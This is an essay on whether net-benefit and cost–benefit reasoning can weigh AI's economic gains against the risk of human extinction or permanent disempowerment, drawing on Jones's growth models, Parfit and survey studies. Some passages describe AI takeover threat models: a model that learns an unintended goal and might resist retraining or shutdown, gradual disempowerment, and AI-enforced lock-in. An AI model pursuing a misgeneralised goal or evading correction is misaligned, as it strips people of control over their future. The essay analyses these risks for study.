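# Irreversible Catastrophe and the Argument from Net Benefit

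## How an argument from net benefit works

A net-benefit argument is the claim that an activity is justified because its total benefits exceed its total harms. Makers of hazardous products have long relied on it, and governments use a more formal version, cost–benefit analysis, to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The same reasoning now appears in debates about advanced AI. People hope the technology will bring large gains, such as faster economic growth and longer lives, but many researchers fear it could also cause human extinction or leave humans alive with no say over their future. Whether the argument still works at that scale depends on why it works in ordinary cases.

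### From a list of effects to a verdict

To judge whether a product or a rule does more good than harm, an analyst first lists its effects on everyone, then converts them to a common unit, nearly always money. If an effect might not happen, the analyst multiplies its value by its probability. The analyst then adds up the benefits and the harms separately and compares the totals.

The US Environmental Protection Agency went through these steps for its limits on fine particles in the air. Robinson's *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution* reports that, for 2032 alone, the agency estimated compliance costs of about $590 million, benefits of over $22 billion, and 2,000 or more deaths averted. In January 2026 the agency stopped putting a money value on the health effects of fine particles and ozone because, according to Bloomberg Government's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge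 Savings to Human Health* (2026), it now thought its past estimates were too uncertain. Robinson objects that leaving the benefits out falsely suggests they are zero, a value that was very unlikely under the agency's own treatment of uncertainty. A harm that nobody knows how to measure is likewise treated as zero when it is left out of the total.

The probability step rests on a quantity called expected value: the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In symbols, with p for probability and v for value,

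EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

By this measure, in an example from the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics*, an act with a 1 in 10 chance of killing someone is five times worse than one with a 1 in 50 chance. People have calculated expected values since the 17th century, but they started using the word "risk" for the expected harm much later. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this usage entered risk analysis with the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, an influential American report on accidents at nuclear power plants.

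### The price of a small risk of death

Deaths have no market price, so analysts need another way to value them in dollars. US agencies use the value of a statistical life, which is the sum used in policy analysis for one death prevented. It is derived from what people pay for small reductions in risk. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) gives a simple example. Someone who will pay $1,000 to cut their yearly risk of death by 1 in 10,000 has a value of a statistical life of $10 million. Ten thousand such people would together pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die that year. The department insists that the figure values reductions in risk and not life as such, and it applies one national figure whatever the age or income of the people at risk.

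In the 1960s and 1970s analysts used the victim's expected earnings instead, which left out most of what a life is worth to the person's family and friends. The modern figure comes mainly from estimates of how much more employers must pay for a riskier job when other things are equal. For its 2013 update the US Department of Transportation found 15 such studies that drew on a good national count of deaths at work, and averaged nine of them to get $9.1 million in 2012 dollars. The six it left out included two with estimates of about $22 million and $36 million, which it considered implausibly high. Leaving those out may well have been right, but it shows how much the figure depends on judgment. Prices and incomes have risen since then, and the department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), as updated in March 2026, gives a figure of $14.2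 million for 2025, so the round number of $10 million is now low.

### Could the winners pay the losers?

Adding up gains and losses needs a defence when they fall on different people. Nineteenth-century utilitarians thought they could add up happiness directly. Most twentieth-century economists gave up on this, as Feldman recounts in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, because nobody had found an accepted way to measure one person's happiness against another's. They could still measure and compare amounts of money.

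In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a way around the problem. Under the Kaldor–Hicks test, a change is an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Kaldor's example was the 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, which had kept grain expensive in Britain. Repeal helped people who bought bread and hurt landowners. It passes the test if the bread buyers could have covered the landowners' losses and still been better off, even if they paid nothing. Kaldor thought that whether the landlords should get any money was "a political question" on which an economist had no special authority.

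The test is therefore much weaker than requiring a Pareto improvement, which is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. It also has a logical flaw, which the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941. When a change gives society more of one good and less of another, the change can pass the test, and then undoing it can pass too. Feldman notes that money gains and losses add up consistently if relative prices stay the same, and that cost–benefit studies normally assume they do. That assumption is reasonable enough for a new road or a safer ladder, since neither will change the price of everything else.

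### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical product has 100 million users and is worth $200 a year to each of them. This is a diffuse benefit, meaning a gain spread over very many people and often small for each. The product also kills 1,000 people a year. The benefits are 100 million × $200, or $20 billion a year. At $10 million per statistical life, the harm is 1,000 × $10 million, or $10 billion a year. The benefits exceed the harm by $10 billion a year, so the product passes.

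It still passes at the 2025 figure of $14.2 million per life, though by a smaller margin. It would fail at anything over $20 million per life, and the two wage studies that the Department of Transportation thought implausible both gave values higher than that. At $10 million per life, it would also fail if it killed more than 2,000 people a year.

The total benefit and harm are the same whoever dies, but most people would want to know who bears the risk. If the victims are users, struck at random, each user runs a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, which is valued at $100 if a statistical life is valued at $10 million. A user who gets $200 for bearing a $100 risk has a good reason to accept it. If the victims are bystanders who never use the product, the product still passes the Kaldor–Hicks test, because the users could put $100 each into a fund, enough for $10 million per death, and keep the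 other $100. But it fails a stricter standard, familiar from the ethics of clinical trials, which requires the benefit to each person to outweigh that person's risk.

### What the example takes for granted

The arithmetic is simple, but it works only because of five features of the example that are easy to overlook.

One assumption in an argument from net benefit is that the loss is small relative to the whole society. A thousand deaths a year is a grave matter in a country of 330 million people, but the country carries on, and so do the prices and wages the analyst used to measure costs and benefits. The value of a statistical life also depends on the risk to each person being small. The US Department of Transportation warns against using a constant value for substantially larger risks, since people can't keep paying $1,000 for each 1-in-10,000 reduction in their risk of death once the total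 takes up a large part of a year's income.

The example also assumes that some people survive to be compensated. The users' fund can't pay the dead, but it can pay their families and anyone the product injures. The Kaldor–Hicks test doesn't require that anyone actually be paid, but the idea of paying them has to make sense.

The chance to revisit the decision also matters. Suppose the estimate of 1,000 deaths was an average of two possibilities: a 90% chance that the product kills 500 people a year and a 10% chance that it kills 5,500. The expected number is still 1,000 (450 plus 550), so the expected net benefit is unchanged. But if the worse possibility is true, the product does $55 billion of harm a year for $20 billion of benefit. In an ordinary market, that mistake would show up in the death statistics, and a regulator could order the product off the shelves. Such harm is bounded, meaning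 that however grave it is, it leaves a society able to notice it, stop it and compensate survivors.

The probabilities come from observed frequencies, based on counts of actual deaths. Hansson, in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), describes this as standard in the analysis of technological risk, where a probability means an objective frequency or tendency and not merely the strength of someone's belief. The price of a life is also based on counted deaths, since the wage studies behind it depend on a complete census of fatal injuries at work.

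Finally, the deaths are largely independent of one another. If each of 100 million users separately runs a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying each year, chance moves the yearly toll very little. The standard deviation is about 32, so in roughly 19 years out of 20 between 940 and 1,060 people die. A product with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing all 100 million users at once would pose the same risk to each user and have the same expected toll of 1,000 deaths a year, but in almost every year it would kill nobody. Multiplying deaths by probability gives both products the same score, although *Risk Ethics* notes that people who reason intuitively about risk commonly put special weight on avoiding very large disasters.

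### Where AI departs from the example

Extinction means that no humans are left. Permanent disempowerment means that humans survive but have permanently lost the ability to steer their collective future. Existential catastrophe covers both, since it means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, follow the philosopher Toby Ord in excluding any disaster from which humanity ever recovers, even if the recovery takes many millennia. This is why Ord can put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next hundred years at about 5%, but the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at only about 1 in 1,000. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) uses "existential risk" more narrowly to mean only a risk of extinction, which leaves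 out a future where people live on without any control over it.

The fear about AI centres on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at almost every intellectual task. Developers train an AI system by rewarding some outputs over others, and the system may learn a different goal from the one they intended. Shulman and Thornley cite a model that learned to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the stage. When researchers moved the coin, the model kept heading right. This is harmless in a game because the researchers can retrain the model, but they might not be able to retrain or switch off a system much more capable than themselves.

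Extinction would destroy the whole society and leave nobody to compensate. Permanent disempowerment would leave survivors, but they would no longer control the courts and treasuries that might pay them. Nobody could revisit the decision after either outcome. The deaths would also not be independent of one another if a single event could kill everyone.

No catastrophe of this kind has ever happened, so there are no frequencies from which to estimate its probability. Shulman and Thornley rely on near-misses, statistical models, trends and published judgments. One of their sources is a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5% probability to AI causing human extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment. This figure is an unreliable degree of belief. They acknowledge that in an earlier survey of such researchers, the answers shifted implausibly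 when the questioners made small changes to the wording. They reply that a policy often needs only the assurance that a risk exceeds some low value. This is a fair point for cheap precautions, but it helps less when the decision depends on the exact number.

Cost–benefit analysis can still deal with some questions about catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley consider a ten-year programme of American spending against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, at a cost of no more than $400 billion. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and suppose that the programme lowers the chance of one by 0.1 percentage points. With a world population under 9 billion, each American's risk of death over the decade falls by at least five-ninths of that, or about 0.055 points. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives in expectation. At $7 million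 per life, the low end of the official range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it at 7% a year for ten years reduces it to $646 billion, which is still more than the programme costs.

Here the net-benefit calculation favours precaution, so the method has no built-in bias towards the product. The weakest number is the 0.1 points, which rests on Shulman and Thornley's judgment rather than on any record of past programmes. The value of a statistical life is more reliable here than one might expect, because the programme changes each person's risk by only about 1 in 18,000 a year, well within the range for which economists designed the measure. The calculation counts only American deaths and leaves out the value of the future that an extinction would cut off.

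## How extinction and permanent disempowerment differ from ordinary harm

Even bounded harm is partly irreversible, because banning a deadly product cannot bring back the people it has killed. In a sense every loss is irreversible, because time runs one way. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) gives the example of someone who plays tennis for an afternoon instead of working and can never have the afternoon back. The word "irreversible" needs a narrower meaning to distinguish extinction from ordinary losses, and Sunstein finds two such meanings in the way environmentalists use it.

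### Lost choices and irreplaceable things

In environmental economics, an act is irreversible in one sense if it closes off a choice that people might want later, when they know more. Sunstein takes an example from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who in 1974 compared preserving a virgin redwood forest with opening it to loggers. If loggers clear the forest and people later find that they valued it more than the timber, they can't get it back. Preserving the forest keeps the choice open, which has a value in itself that economists call option value.

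Every option in a choice often carries some irreversible loss. A power company that builds cleaner plants to slow climate change can't get its money back if the danger turns out to be small. Delaying a life-saving technology is irreversible for anyone who dies during the wait. So knowing that a choice has irreversible effects isn't enough to decide which option to take.

The other meaning of irreversibility comes from environmental ethics and concerns things that are irreplaceable. People who mourn a lost species don't see the loss as a sum of money that someone could repay. Sunstein adds that something irreplaceable need not be infinitely valuable. People will pay only so much to protect elephants, and parents take some precautions for their children but not others. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) applies both meanings to public health, including the overuse of antibiotics.

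Extinction is irreversible in both senses. It ends every choice that people might have made later, and it destroys the only humanity there is.

### How hard a loss is to undo

Most losses lie between the tennis game and the end of the species. Sunstein suggests asking what it would cost to restore the earlier state. How long it would take matters too. A car park can become a field again at a price. A changed climate is harder to restore, since some greenhouse gases stay in the air for centuries, but people would still be around to wait or to pay for removing them. A 60-million-year-old forest, such as Korup in Cameroon, will not grow back on any timescale that matters to people, and a lost species is probably gone for good.

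A single death is hard to place on this scale because it is final for the person who dies, yet human society goes on. Tens of millions of people die every year, and others take over their work and bring up their children. A loss can also be permanent without being grave, as in Sunstein's example of losing a wisdom tooth.

Extinction is the extreme case of a loss that is hard to undo. It also differs in kind from other losses, because nobody would be left to bear the burden of undoing it.

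Even human extinction might not end civilisation. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) puts the chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation at more than 50%, if most other mammals survived, and the chance that aliens would otherwise settle this part of the cosmos at around 50%. If both are 50%, human extinction would leave the region permanently empty only a quarter of the time. Preventing extinction would then be worth about 75% less than it first appears, provided the replacements were as good as humans. These probabilities are guesses, and the conclusion matters only to someone who cares about civilisation in general. It doesn't reduce the loss to the people who die, and it doesn't answer anyone who thinks humanity is irreplaceable in Sunstein's sense.

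### What would make disempowerment permanent?

Extinction is permanent for biological reasons, but the claim that disempowerment is permanent is a forecast about politics over an unlimited period, which makes it much harder to establish. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses a suitably strict definition, under which humanity must have lost both its influence over the long-term course of civilisation and every realistic means of getting it back. People who delegate decisions to machines do not meet this definition if they can still take the decisions back. People who do meet it could still be alive and prosperous.

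*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how humanity could be permanently disempowered without a sudden takeover. It starts from the observation that economies and states serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. About 60% of US national income goes to labour, and a similar share of spending comes from consumers, most of whom earn their money by working. Governments need taxpayers to fund them and soldiers to defend them, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

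If AI systems come to do most of the work, institutions depend less on people. Firms that keep humans in charge lose business to firms that don't. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, much as some oil-rich states can ignore theirs. Automated police and armies have no people in them who might refuse an order, and good enough surveillance allows a state to stop a revolt before it starts.

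Kulveit and colleagues also explain why replacing lost wages with regular state payments could backfire. Citizens would depend on the state for their income, but the state would no longer need their taxes. At the mild end, which the researchers call relative disempowerment, people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy. At the severe end, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford land, energy and food.

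This explains well how people might lose their bargaining power, but it explains less completely why they would never regain it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes that human institutions have a threshold of capacity, below which anyone trying to rebuild them must compete for investment with highly optimised AI systems. That would make recovery expensive, but not necessarily impossible.

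Research on "lock-in" tries to explain how a regime could become permanent. Past regimes changed because rulers died, their successors wanted different things, and rebels or foreign powers intervened. Forethought argues that advanced AI could remove each of these causes. Drawing on earlier work by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, it describes a dominant power that trains an AI to enforce a constitution and puts it in charge of robotic police and soldiers. The power stores copies of the AI in several places and periodically reloads the original to check that later versions have not drifted from it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a regime could secure the permanent loyalty of AI supporters much more easily than that of human ones.

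Beliefs might also become fixed. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models people and a language model that keep learning from one another's stated beliefs. The outcome depends on the spectral radius, which here measures how much a belief gains strength as it circulates. If it is below 1, everyone reaches the truth with probability 1, but if it is above 1, at least one participant reaches the truth with probability 0. In a group of 101, it exceeds 1 whenever the people and the AI each give the other's reports more than a tenth of full weight. The model does not establish how this feedback would interact with influences that correct people's beliefs, such as evidence from outside the loop.

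The constitution example assumes that developers can make an AI reliably pursue a fixed goal for a very long time, which many people worried about AI doubt. However, human disempowerment could last without such a stable regime. AI systems might replace one another many times, and humans would stay powerless as long as none of these changes returned control to them.

There are good reasons to doubt that disempowerment would last. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios show a society sliding into disaster without meaningful opposition. Jedlička argues that they include the feedback that worsens the slide and omit the feedback that would slow it, although people have often resisted new technologies or changed how they used them. This is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss regulation and taxes on AI and think people can still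 intervene. But they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because competition rewards whoever evades them. Jedlička's objection seems strongest for the early stages, while governments still need workers and soldiers, and weaker once they don't.

Holden Karnofsky, who argued on the blog Cold Takes that AI could lead to societies stable for billions of years, admitted in *Weak point in "most important century"* that the case was "pretty hand-wavy". Later work on lock-in is more detailed but still about institutions that nobody has built.

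Disempowerment is unlikely to be permanent if humans have even a small, steady chance of regaining control each year. If that chance were 1%, independent of other years, the chance that they would still be powerless after 500 years would be about 0.7% (0.99⁵⁰⁰). If it were 1 in 10,000, they would probably still be powerless after 500 years (95%) but almost certainly not after 100,000. Disempowerment would be permanent only if the yearly chance of recovery kept falling towards zero. The lock-in arguments give reasons why it might, but they don't show that it would. Centuries without control would still be a terrible loss for the people living through them, even if Ord's strict definition would not count this as an existential catastrophe.

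### The same expected deaths, a different loss

Suppose a world of 8 billion people faces either a 1% chance that everybody dies or the certain death of 80 million people. The expected number of deaths is the same in both cases, since 1% of 8 billion is 80 million. If a lottery picks the 80 million, each person's risk of death is also the same.

The Second World War killed roughly eighty million people, but survivors buried the dead, rebuilt the cities and had children, and the world's population soon passed its pre-war level. Extinction would leave no survivors to do any of this. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) explains the difference by the timing of deaths. A species of mortals can go on indefinitely because people die at different times and the generations overlap, and extinction ends that overlap.

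An expected death toll leaves all this out because it measures only deaths. How much the omission matters depends on whether the people who would have lived later have moral weight.

### Parfit's comparison

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Nearly everyone agrees that each outcome is worse than the one before. Parfit asked whether the bigger step is from peace to the 99% war or from the 99% war to extinction. He expected most people to choose the first, but he thought the second was much bigger, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion years.

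Parfit's answer looks wrong on a person-affecting view, which here means one that counts only the interests of people who already exist. In a population of 8 billion, the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion people, and extinction would kill another 80 million. The survivors of such a war would probably also have shorter and harder lives, so they would have less to lose. On this view, extinction is still an immense disaster, but the death of 99% is nearly as bad.

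An impersonal view also counts people who might never exist, and this can reverse the answer. If each descendant counts as much as one of the people killed, the step to extinction is the bigger one when the survivors would have had more than 7.84 billion descendants. At today's birth rate, that many people are born in about 60 years. A much smaller population would take longer, but not long compared with the age of the species.

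*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) quotes a far larger estimate, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative figure of at least 10¹⁶ future lives of normal length. Even if survivors of the 99% war had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching such a future, extinction would mean an expected loss of 10¹³ lives, more than a thousand times the number killed in the 99% war.

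So the disagreement is mostly about ethics, and the exact number of future people hardly matters. The impersonal answer depends on the premises that it is good to create happy people and that future lives would on balance be happy. Someone who thinks that an absence of people harms nobody will reject the first premise. Others may accept it but expect the future to contain more misery than happiness, and so conclude that extinction would prevent a great deal of harm.

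A person might also take a position between these views, giving no weight to unborn people but still thinking it a great loss if all art, science and memory ended. These are irreplaceable things in Sunstein's sense, and losing them would also make the last 1% of deaths worse than their number alone would.

### Should society try harder to avoid large disasters?

Some people think that 1,000 deaths in one disaster are worse than 1,000 separate deaths, even apart from any effect on future generations. Economists call this catastrophe aversion. In 1980 the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* that it conflicts with the appealing idea that people should share risks equally.

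Two people are enough to show the conflict. Under one policy, one person is certain to die and the other is safe. Under a fairer policy, each has an independent 50% chance of dying. The expected toll is one death either way. But the fairer policy brings a 25% chance that both die, along with a 25% chance that neither does. If D(k) is the badness of k deaths, the fairer policy is better only when

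¼D(0) + ½D(1) + ¼D(2) < D(1), or D(0) + D(2) < 2D(1)

If the badness of zero deaths is set at zero, a planner who favours equal risks must treat two deaths together as less than twice as bad as one, whereas a catastrophe-averse planner treats them as more than twice as bad. So no planner who judges policies by the expected badness of the death toll can favour both equal risks and the avoidance of catastrophe. A planner could favour both by valuing fairness separately from the death toll, but this needs a more complicated rule.

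Catastrophe aversion can also lead a planner to increase everyone's risk of death. Suppose a planner dislikes large disasters enough to choose the certain death of 81 million people, picked by lottery, over a 1% chance that all 8 billion die. That choice raises each person's risk of death from 1% to 1.0125%. If people care only about their own survival, the planner has worsened everyone's prospects to avoid the chance of everyone dying together. People do care about other things, such as whether their children and their culture survive them. But then extinction is worse because of those things, and the planner should count them directly.

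Catastrophe aversion, which counts each extra death as somewhat worse than the last, is a poor substitute for Parfit's argument. If the badness rises smoothly, 7.92 billion deaths are nearly as bad as 8 billion. Parfit's argument depends on a jump at the very end, when the last people who could have had descendants die.

In *Assessing Risky Social Situations* (2010), the economist Marc Fleurbaey proposed that a planner should score each possible final outcome as a whole, including how unequal it is, and then average the scores by probability. An outcome's score is the level of well-being that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. He reasoned that if one policy leads to a better distribution than another whatever happens, the planner has no good reason to choose the other.

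In the example above, this approach favours the gamble with extinction. Suppose each survivor scores 1 and each dead person scores 0, and the overall score reflects a dislike of inequality by averaging the square roots of people's scores and squaring the result. The certain death of 1% then scores 0.99², or 0.9801. The 1% chance of extinction scores 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0, or 0.99. The gamble scores higher because everyone shares the same fate, whereas the certain loss leaves 80 million people much worse off than the rest. This is a reasonable way to think about fairness among the living, but it treats extinction as free of inequality and gives no weight to the future that extinction would prevent. A planner would have to include future people in the calculation before relying on it here.

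Judging policies by their final outcomes can also conflict with what everyone wants. In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) imagine two people, Ann and Bob, who share the same attitudes to risk. Under the first policy, Ann gets a small benefit for certain and Bob has a 1% chance of a large benefit. Under the second, Ann has a 98% chance of the small benefit, a 1% chance of the large one and a 1% chance of nothing, while Bob has a 2% chance of the small benefit. Both want the first policy, Ann because she prefers certainty and Bob because he will probably get nothing either way and prefers the chance of the large benefit. But the chances are correlated so that, in every possible outcome, the two policies give out the same benefits and differ only in who gets which. A planner who looks impartially at final outcomes therefore has to call the policies equally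 good, although Ann and Bob both prefer the first.

### How people judge extinction when asked

Schubert and colleagues tested Parfit's guess about public opinion. They changed the war to an unspecified catastrophe and the 99% to 80%, to make recovery more believable. Participants first ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% or the one between 80% and 100%. The researchers counted participants who chose the second as finding extinction uniquely bad.

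The main study had 1,251 British participants. Of the 257 who saw the plain version, 213 gave the expected ranking, and only 50 of those 213 (23%) found extinction uniquely bad. In other versions, the victims were zebras, or the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. Some participants read a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, and others read that humanity, if it survived, would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness. The team repeated the study with 855 Americans, and ran two of the versions with 196 Oxford students and with 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause.

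| Version | British | American | Oxford students | Existential-risk supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | | |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | | |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | | |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The percentages are shares of those who gave the expected ranking. In the three public and student samples, all the differences from the plain version were statistically significant except the one for sterilisation in the American sample.

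Parfit was right about most people's first answer. Schubert and colleagues think it comes partly from sympathy with the immediate victims and partly from not thinking about the long term. The zebra and sterilisation results fit the first explanation, and the effect of the reminder fits the second. But a reminder also gives participants a hint about the answer the researcher wants. The utopian version goes further, since it describes a perfect future in detail and then says that extinction would lose all human knowledge and culture forever. Its results show that people value a wonderful future if they are promised one, but not what they would think about an ordinary, uncertain future. In another of the team's surveys, Americans expected the future to be only about as good as the present.

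The same team ran the American and Oxford repeats. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) later ran new surveys in the United States and China for *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, but did not repeat the three-way comparison. They found that 66% to 70% of participants thought extinction within the next century would be bad, 7% to 9% thought it would be good, and the rest thought neither. Schubert and colleagues found that 78% called extinction bad, but they offered only "bad" and "not bad" as answers, so the figures don't show that opinion changed.

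Americans in one of the newer surveys ranked preventing extinction sixth out of eight social priorities, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Yet two of the reasons people endorsed most strongly for thinking extinction bad were that it would destroy all human progress and that we have a duty to protect future generations. So many people accept reasons of the kind Parfit gave, even if they don't act on them when they rank priorities. This doesn't settle whether Parfit was right, but it means a government can't assume that the public shares his view, or that it has thought the question through and rejected it.

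### When nobody is left to pay or be paid

The Kaldor–Hicks test requires winners who could compensate losers. When a factory pollutes a river, the owners, the people downstream and the money all exist. After extinction, no one is left to pay or receive compensation, and there are no prices in which to state the amount, so the test gives no result rather than a very bad one.

The winners could compensate people for the risk in advance, while everyone is alive to receive the money, but the payments would be hard to fund. At $14.2 million per statistical life, a 1% risk of death comes to $142,000 per person, or about $47 trillion for 330 million Americans. That is more than the country produces in a year, and the value per life holds only for much smaller risks anyway. Even if a technology promised enough growth to cover the payments, most of that growth would arrive only if the catastrophe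 didn't happen, so the winners would have to pay now with wealth they do not yet have. The payments would also reach only people alive today, so relying on them assumes a person-affecting view.

Permanent disempowerment creates a different problem, because it could pass the test. In the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people might be richer than ever, so a comparison of incomes would show a gain. But they would have lost influence over their own future, including any way to make sure the income continued. Nobody knows what payment, if any, would make up for that. Sunstein quotes a similar point from the US Supreme Court, which wrote in a case about oil exploration in Alaska that environmental injury "can seldom be adequately remedied by money damages".

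A risk of extinction that fails the compensation test could still be acceptable, but anyone weighing it against a benefit has to value survival directly, in terms of well-being. The economist Charles Jones does this when he weighs extinction risk against the benefits of AI-driven growth.

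## Weighing economic growth against the risk of extinction

Economists who compare extinction with growth measure both in utility, a number that stands for how well off people are. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, explains in the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026) how little the usual formula has to change. Economists normally add up the utility people get from consumption in each future year, giving later years less weight. Leigh includes a survival term, S, which is 1 while humanity exists and 0 once it has died out:

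W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) u(c) S dt

Here W is society's welfare, c is consumption, u(c) is the utility it brings, ρ is the discount rate (the rate at which later years count for less), and E is the expected value. A depression lowers c for some years, after which it recovers. Extinction sets S to 0 permanently and removes all the utility that would have followed.

Growth can be weighed against the risk of extinction even though extinction leaves no survivors, unlike in the Kaldor–Hicks test, which requires that the winners could compensate the losers. Leigh compares advanced AI to a bridge that halves travel time but has a tiny chance of collapsing and killing everyone on it. To decide whether to open the bridge, a planner has to know how much the saved time is worth compared with staying alive.

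### How long should people run a dangerous AI?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, built a simple model of this choice. While people run an advanced AI, consumption per person grows at a rate g, but each year there is also a probability δ that the AI kills everyone. After T years, consumption has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the probability that humanity has survived has fallen to e^(−δT). To keep things simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and that any survivors then enjoy the higher consumption forever. Being dead has a utility of zero. Expected welfare is proportional to

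e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

The size of the population and the discount rate multiply the whole expression, so they don't affect the best choice of T.

Running the AI slightly longer brings a probability δ of losing u(c). It also raises consumption by gc, and each extra unit of consumption adds u′(c), the marginal utility. People should therefore continue as long as

δu(c) ≤ gc × u′(c)

Dividing both sides by δc × u′(c) gives

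v(c) ≤ g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c))

The quantity v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar then matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. The best time to stop is when v(c) reaches g/δ.

Jones estimates today's v(c) from the value of a statistical life. If the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left is worth $10 million, each year is worth $250,000. Average consumption in the United States is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. Jones then sets g at 10%, about five times the normal American growth rate, and tries values of 1% and 2% for δ, which he calls "completely made up".

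If δ is 2%, g/δ is 5. The value of a year of life, v(c), is already 6, so people shouldn't run the AI at all. If δ is 1%, g/δ is 10, and they should run it until v(c) reaches 10.

How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists describe this with a coefficient of relative risk aversion. When the coefficient is 1, utility is logarithmic, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount. When it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. With today's consumption set to 1, the two cases work out as follows:

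- **Coefficient of 1:** v(c) = 6 + ln c. This reaches 10 when ln c is 4, so consumption has to rise 55-fold. At 10% growth that takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%.
- **Coefficient of 2:** v(c) = 7c − 1. This reaches 10 when c is 11/7, a rise of 57%. That takes four and a half years, and the chance of extinction is about 4%.

So a planner with logarithmic utility should accept a one-in-three chance of ending humanity in exchange for a 55-fold rise in living standards. For comparison, American GDP per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. A planner with a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2 should stop after a few years.

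Jones points out that poorer people have more to gain from consumption, so they should be more willing to gamble. With a coefficient of 2 and δ at 2%, an average American should refuse to start the AI, but anyone who consumes less than 86% of the American average should want to start it.

### Why infinite wealth justifies only a small risk

Jones's second model replaces the yearly danger with a single risk of extinction at the moment people adopt the AI. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The model's risk cut-off is the highest probability of extinction at which adopting the AI is still worthwhile.

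With any coefficient above 1, utility is bounded, meaning that well-being approaches a ceiling however much people consume. If the coefficient is 2, Jones's utility function is 7 − 1/c. An average American today has a utility of 6, and infinite consumption would raise it only to 7, a gain of one-seventh of the maximum. Once discounting is included, ordinary growth would deliver half of that gain anyway, so the AI would add only a fourteenth of the maximum. A planner should therefore not accept a risk of extinction above 1/14, or 7.1%. If the coefficient is 3, people today are only a thirteenth below the ceiling, and ordinary growth delivers two-thirds of the gain, so the cut-off is 1/39, or 2.6%.

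Jones also considers an AI that halves the death rate, which in the model doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. This changes the cut-offs far more than extra wealth does:

| Coefficient | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

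Exactly logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and prefers coefficients of relative risk aversion above 1.

Longer lives raise the cut-off so much because lives saved and lives risked are measured in the same unit. Extra consumption adds little for people already near the ceiling on utility, but an extra year of life adds a whole year at nearly full utility. Once the AI halves mortality, the cut-off is almost the same whether growth is 10% or infinite. For anyone with a coefficient of 2 or 3, the case for taking a large risk therefore depends almost entirely on AI's medical benefits.

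But part of this gain comes from having more people. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow permanently faster, and the planner adds up the utility of everyone alive. The effect becomes very large when the planner gives the distant future more weight. In one of Jones's examples with infinite consumption and a coefficient of 2, lowering the discount rate reduces the cut-off from 7.1% to 3.1% if mortality stays the same. If the AI halves mortality, the same change raises the cut-off from 30% to 91%, because the larger population makes the future with AI worth about 11 times as much as the future without it.

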